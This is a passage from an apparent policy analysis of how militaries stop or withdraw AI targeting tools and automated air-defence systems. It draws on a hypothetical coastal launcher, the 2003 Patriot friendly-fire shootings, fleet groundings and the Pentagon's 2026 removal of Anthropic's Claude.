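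Lewis proposes that militaries start asking developers for features that prevent civilian harm, which he says developers do not supply because militaries rarely ask for them. In the coastal case, such a feature could be as simple as a function that lists every open nomination that relies on a given label. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants Congress to hold a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants, including what part AI plays. It notes that American targeting had come to include several intelligence sources, teams that advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation of the target before approval.

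Legal scholars have tried to widen the debate after Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes that debate as centred on the narrow question of whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. The answer matters for deactivation because it determines whether a model or a database needs correcting. But even a complete answer would leave open whether anyone had the time and the records to catch the mistake. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict itself gives forces reason to learn from the strike and prevent the next one.

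No military appears to have announced publicly that it paused a target-recommendation tool because of errors. American use of Maven grew after Minab. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official James Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September, and that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. A unit could still have switched off a faulty function and told only its own staff. Because the tool's use in individual strikes is classified, a pause would probably be classified too.

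## When does stopping mean withdrawing a whole system?

The coastal unit's air-defence launcher had no part in the ferry error, but it can also make mistakes. Suppose that a week later, in automatic mode, it misidentifies a passenger plane descending towards the local airport as an incoming missile. The operator can switch the launcher to manual mode. The commander may prefer to stand the whole unit down until engineers have examined the equipment. If every launcher of that model has the fault, the navy may want to take them all out of use, as air forces do when they ground a fleet. If the fault is in a software product that several services share, the defence minister may have to withdraw the product.

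| Stop | Who can order it | Time it takes | What the force loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher goes from automatic to manual mode | The operator at the console | Seconds, once the operator notices the problem | Speed against incoming missiles |
| Unit stands down | Its commander, or a headquarters above | Minutes to hours, depending on communications | Protection for everyone the unit covers |
| Fleet is grounded | The head of the service, or the office responsible for the type's safety | About a day to impose, often weeks or months to lift | Every mission of that type, and the crews' practice |
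| Software product leaves service | The minister or head of government | Months, if a replacement has to take over first | Whatever the product did, until a replacement works |

The operator can act in time to save the next plane but can do nothing about the same fault at other bases. Dealing with the fault in every launcher of the model takes an order from the navy, which may arrive long after the launcher has fired.

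### "Before unacceptable levels of damage occur"

The launcher in automatic mode is an operator-supervised weapon system, so its operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The US Department of Defense does not set a limit in seconds or shots, or say who decides what is unacceptable. Whether a particular launcher meets the definition depends on how fast it fires, how fast its operators react and what is in the sky.

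Suppose an automatic launcher mistakes something for a salvo of missiles and fires one interceptor at it every 8 seconds. The operator needs 40 seconds after the first launch to notice the mistake and switch to manual mode, and in that time the launcher fires 40 ÷ 8 = 5 more interceptors. If each flies for 30 seconds, four of the six are still in the air when the operator switches modes, and the switch does not call them back.

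| Time to notice and switch | Further launches | Total fired | Still in flight at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 seconds | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 seconds | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 56 seconds | 7 | 8 | 4 |

If the launcher holds eight interceptors, it will already be empty when an operator who takes 56 seconds switches it to manual. A commander can also reduce the number of launches before the switch by lowering the rate of fire. At one shot every 16 seconds, a 40-second delay allows two more launches instead of five, but the launcher would then fire half as many interceptors at a real salvo.

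The harm from six wrong shots depends on the targets. If the radar was tracking birds or false echoes, the unit has wasted six expensive missiles, a loss most commanders would accept in return for a fast defence. If the launcher was firing at airliners, even one hit is unacceptable, and an operator who reacts only after the first launch is too late. The same launcher and operator could therefore meet the definition at night over an empty sea but fail it on a summer afternoon under an air route.

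The definition covers what designers must provide but gives little guidance on when a commander should use automatic mode. The exemption from senior review is meant for "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which automatic fire makes the most sense because no crew could approve each shot. A coastal launcher may stay in automatic mode even though most days bring no attack, because nobody can predict when one will come.

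### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allied countries added 22, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), another panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The units' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

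Late on 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Tornado had begun its descent to base when a symbol on the battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery crew. The battery automatically queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply, most probably because that system had lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

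The inquiry found many contributory causes. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that its software was choosing targets. One set of identification codes used by all coalition aircraft was not loaded. Crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

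Switching to manual mode would not have saved the Tornado because, according to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves. They followed the rules of engagement and believed the symbol, much as the coastal officer believed the label "landing ship". The inquiry suggests that waiting might have worked, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target really is an incoming missile, a crew that waits may lose its radar and be killed.

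Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). By then everyone in the Patriot force had reason to know that the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

Official sources leave it unclear what commanders had ordered in between. In the usual account, they had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, and the missiles launched when a crew brought its launchers to "ready" while the computer was still in automatic mode. Neither the British summary nor the published summary of the Defense Science Board's report mentions such an order, and the board's full report is classified. If this account is right, the order changed the status of the launchers but not the mode of the system. A launcher on standby cannot fire, but once the crew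 makes it ready, the system can fire at whatever the computer has already decided to shoot at. A stop order would therefore have to name the automatic mode as well as the launcher.

According to the published findings, the system that identifies friendly aircraft by coded signals had performed "very poorly", as it had in training exercises. Batteries, radar planes and warships did not have a common picture of the sky. The board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Commanders could hardly have rebuilt software, displays and training in eleven days.

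The board reports that the computers mistook one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as the anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as the ballistic missile. If commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by forbidding fire at anti-radiation missiles, the F/A-18 would have been no safer, because the batteries were there to shoot down ballistic missiles.

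Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. Nobody died, but friendly pilots had begun to treat the system as a threat.

### Why nobody could simply switch the Patriots off

With hindsight, it is easy to argue that commanders should have stood the Patriot batteries down after one shot down the Tornado. During the 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or over 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. The batteries' protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to airspace where most of the traffic was friendly.

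But the nine missiles were real and threatened areas the Patriots had been assigned to defend. The board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and reports that none of these missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Without the Patriots, some of the nine might have hit a crowded base. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, so they wanted to intercept the missiles at high altitude.

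On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery there had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown until the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, so a short planned stop might have saved the soldiers. A commander who worries about leaving troops undefended can therefore make the mistake of keeping a system running too long.

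The two shootings killed three aircrew, but they occurred in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,500. Standing everything down was a poor answer because it would have removed a small risk from each flight and exposed thousands of troops on the ground. It would also have needed a clear chain of command, but authority was split between the land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the US Army's air-defence units, and an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defence. An order from either would have reached the battery that shot down the Tornado only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

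Smaller changes could have protected the pilots and kept most of the defence:

- narrower criteria for what counts as an anti-radiation missile, based on Iraqi weapons
- return routes for aircraft that avoid the batteries' arcs of fire, which the board called safe return corridors
- a check of each aircraft's identification system after take-off, which the British commander added to the inquiry's recommendations
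- loading the missing identification codes into every battery

None of these switches off a launcher, and a policy that mentions only disengaging and deactivating leaves them out. For the longer term, the board recommended a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control, which meant new software, displays and training. It expected the Patriot to merge fully into its successor only around 2015. The existing batteries would remain the main defence until then, so the board wanted the army to keep upgrading them. A force can seldom withdraw a system that it depends on for protection when it has no replacement.

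### Grounding a fleet

A grounding order forbids the use of every item of a type until someone has found the fault or ruled it out. Unlike the trigger "unintended behaviour", it clearly covers launchers that share the faulty software but have not yet malfunctioned.

The best-known cases involve aircraft. In December 2023 the American services grounded their V-22 Osprey transport aircraft after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen. Forces with other transport aircraft could still move people in those. The services lifted the order about three months later, but crews who had not flown all winter had to practise before returning to normal missions. The Osprey carries a crew and is not an autonomous weapon, but a grounding would have similar effects on any fleet whose operators need practice.

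Directive 3000.09 has no clause on standing down units or grounding fleets, but some of its rules affect how long a grounding of autonomous weapons would last. Engineers must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. They must also retest software that changes after the main operational tests, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and test any new operating state. Careful retesting lengthens a grounding that quick reprogramming would otherwise shorten. A service at war will be tempted to skimp on the retesting, and a fix for one fault can then introduce another.

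The weapons then have to receive the corrected software. Suppose the navy in the coastal case grounds all loitering munitions with the faulty ship library, and 400 of them are in depots. If a technician needs 15 minutes to open, update and check each munition, the work takes 100 hours, or 25 hours for four teams working around the clock. Before that, the engineers may need weeks to correct and test the library. The navy could save much of that time by deleting the one class of landing ship from the library, which takes little testing, but the munitions would return to service unable to recognise that class.

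Withdrawing munitions from use disrupts a force less than withdrawing aircraft, because crews rarely fly munitions in peacetime. Withdrawing air-defence launchers is more disruptive, because each one withdrawn leaves the base it protects open to attack. A navy could withdraw its launchers in rotation, a third at a time, and accept that those still in use have the fault.

### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

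In 2026 the Pentagon removed a software product from its systems because of a dispute over terms of use. The dates are unusually well documented, but nobody had reported that the software malfunctioned, so the case is evidence only of how long a removal takes.

The product was Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using the model for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), he set a six-month period for handing its services over to another provider. The designation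 became formal in March.

The Pentagon had a replacement available within hours of the order, when Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal for classified military work (NPR, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). But in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, still expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

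Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools. That was 220 days after the order; an internal memorandum had allowed 180.

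Accounts of the last months differ. According to the Taiwanese report *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Michael's remark about Maven does not necessarily conflict with this, because other systems also contained the model. The report also quotes a former defence official who said that such tools are not plug and play and that removing them after integration is painful.

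Michael disagrees that the change was painful, at least for users. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was the official in charge of the change, so he had reason to call it a success, and no published test compares target nominations before and after it. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, and the Pentagon now wants several.

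The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude in fewer than 220 days. An administrator could have blocked access on the first afternoon, but every function that relied on the model would have failed during a war. The department chose to keep Claude running until other models could take over. If Claude had been producing dangerous errors, commanders would have had to either work with those errors for up to seven months or do without the functions. To remove a faulty product quickly without losing its functions, a ministry needs a second product that is already connected and tested.

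Two courts have ruled differently on the dispute. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked the president's government-wide ban. Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the order leaves the Pentagon free to drop the model and choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

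The appeals court majority in Washington worried about systems stopping without the user's order. Its opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), refers to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail. The June presidential memorandum, which forbids outside parties from disabling military AI without approval, rests on the same concern. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Both positions can be right, because a force needs to be able to stop its software and to be sure that nobody else can stop it at the wrong moment.

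### Weighing a stop against carrying on

The coastal commander has to compare two dangers that are hard to estimate. Suppose the faulty launcher in automatic mode has a one in 1,000 chance per hour of shooting down a plane with 100 people on board, an expected loss of 0.1 deaths per hour. Suppose also that 20 more people would die if an attack came while the launcher was in manual mode, because the defence would be slower. The two risks are equal when the chance of an attack is 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 per hour, or one in 200. In a quiet week the chance is lower than that, and the commander should switch to manual. If the enemy is already fuelling missiles across the strait, the chance is far higher, and the launcher should stay in automatic mode.

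The sum leaves out that nobody knows the real chance that a newly discovered fault will recur, and that a commander under threat will tend to guess low. It also leaves out that the passengers are civilians, whom the law does not allow a commander simply to trade against soldiers. But the law also requires feasible precautions, and an obvious one here is to ask air traffic control to close the approach for a few hours, which removes the danger to the planes and leaves the launcher in automatic mode. The crews of the 2003 batteries had no such easy option, because the aircraft overhead were fighting in the same war.

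Stopping part of a system can create a new danger. If one launcher on the coast is in manual mode and its neighbour is in automatic, each crew may assume that the other is covering a gap between them. A crew coming on shift may also misread which mode it has inherited. The interface clause in Directive 3000.09 requires displays to show what the operator does and what the system does, which helps the crew of that launcher but not the crews of neighbouring ones. A commander who orders a change of mode should therefore tell the neighbouring crews as well.

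An operator who has watched an automatic launcher for two years may never have fired it by hand under pressure. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust the software, and giving them more control without more practice would have added a decision they were not ready to make. Manual mode is a usable alternative only if crews drill in it regularly, which takes training hours and keeps the launcher out of its fastest mode during the drills.

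A requirement for a fallback would address most of this, because a force could then stop a system without losing everything the system did. The Department of Defense requires training in a system's capabilities and limits, tests under realistic conditions and clear procedures for switching functions off, but it does not require anything to take over once they are off. Paragraph J of the Political Declaration and NATO's principles mention disengaging and deactivating systems but don't mention a replacement. The Senate committee's draft defence bill comes closest, since it includes fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. If Congress keeps that wording, it will still matter whether "allow" means only a switch on the console or also a crew that has practised using it.
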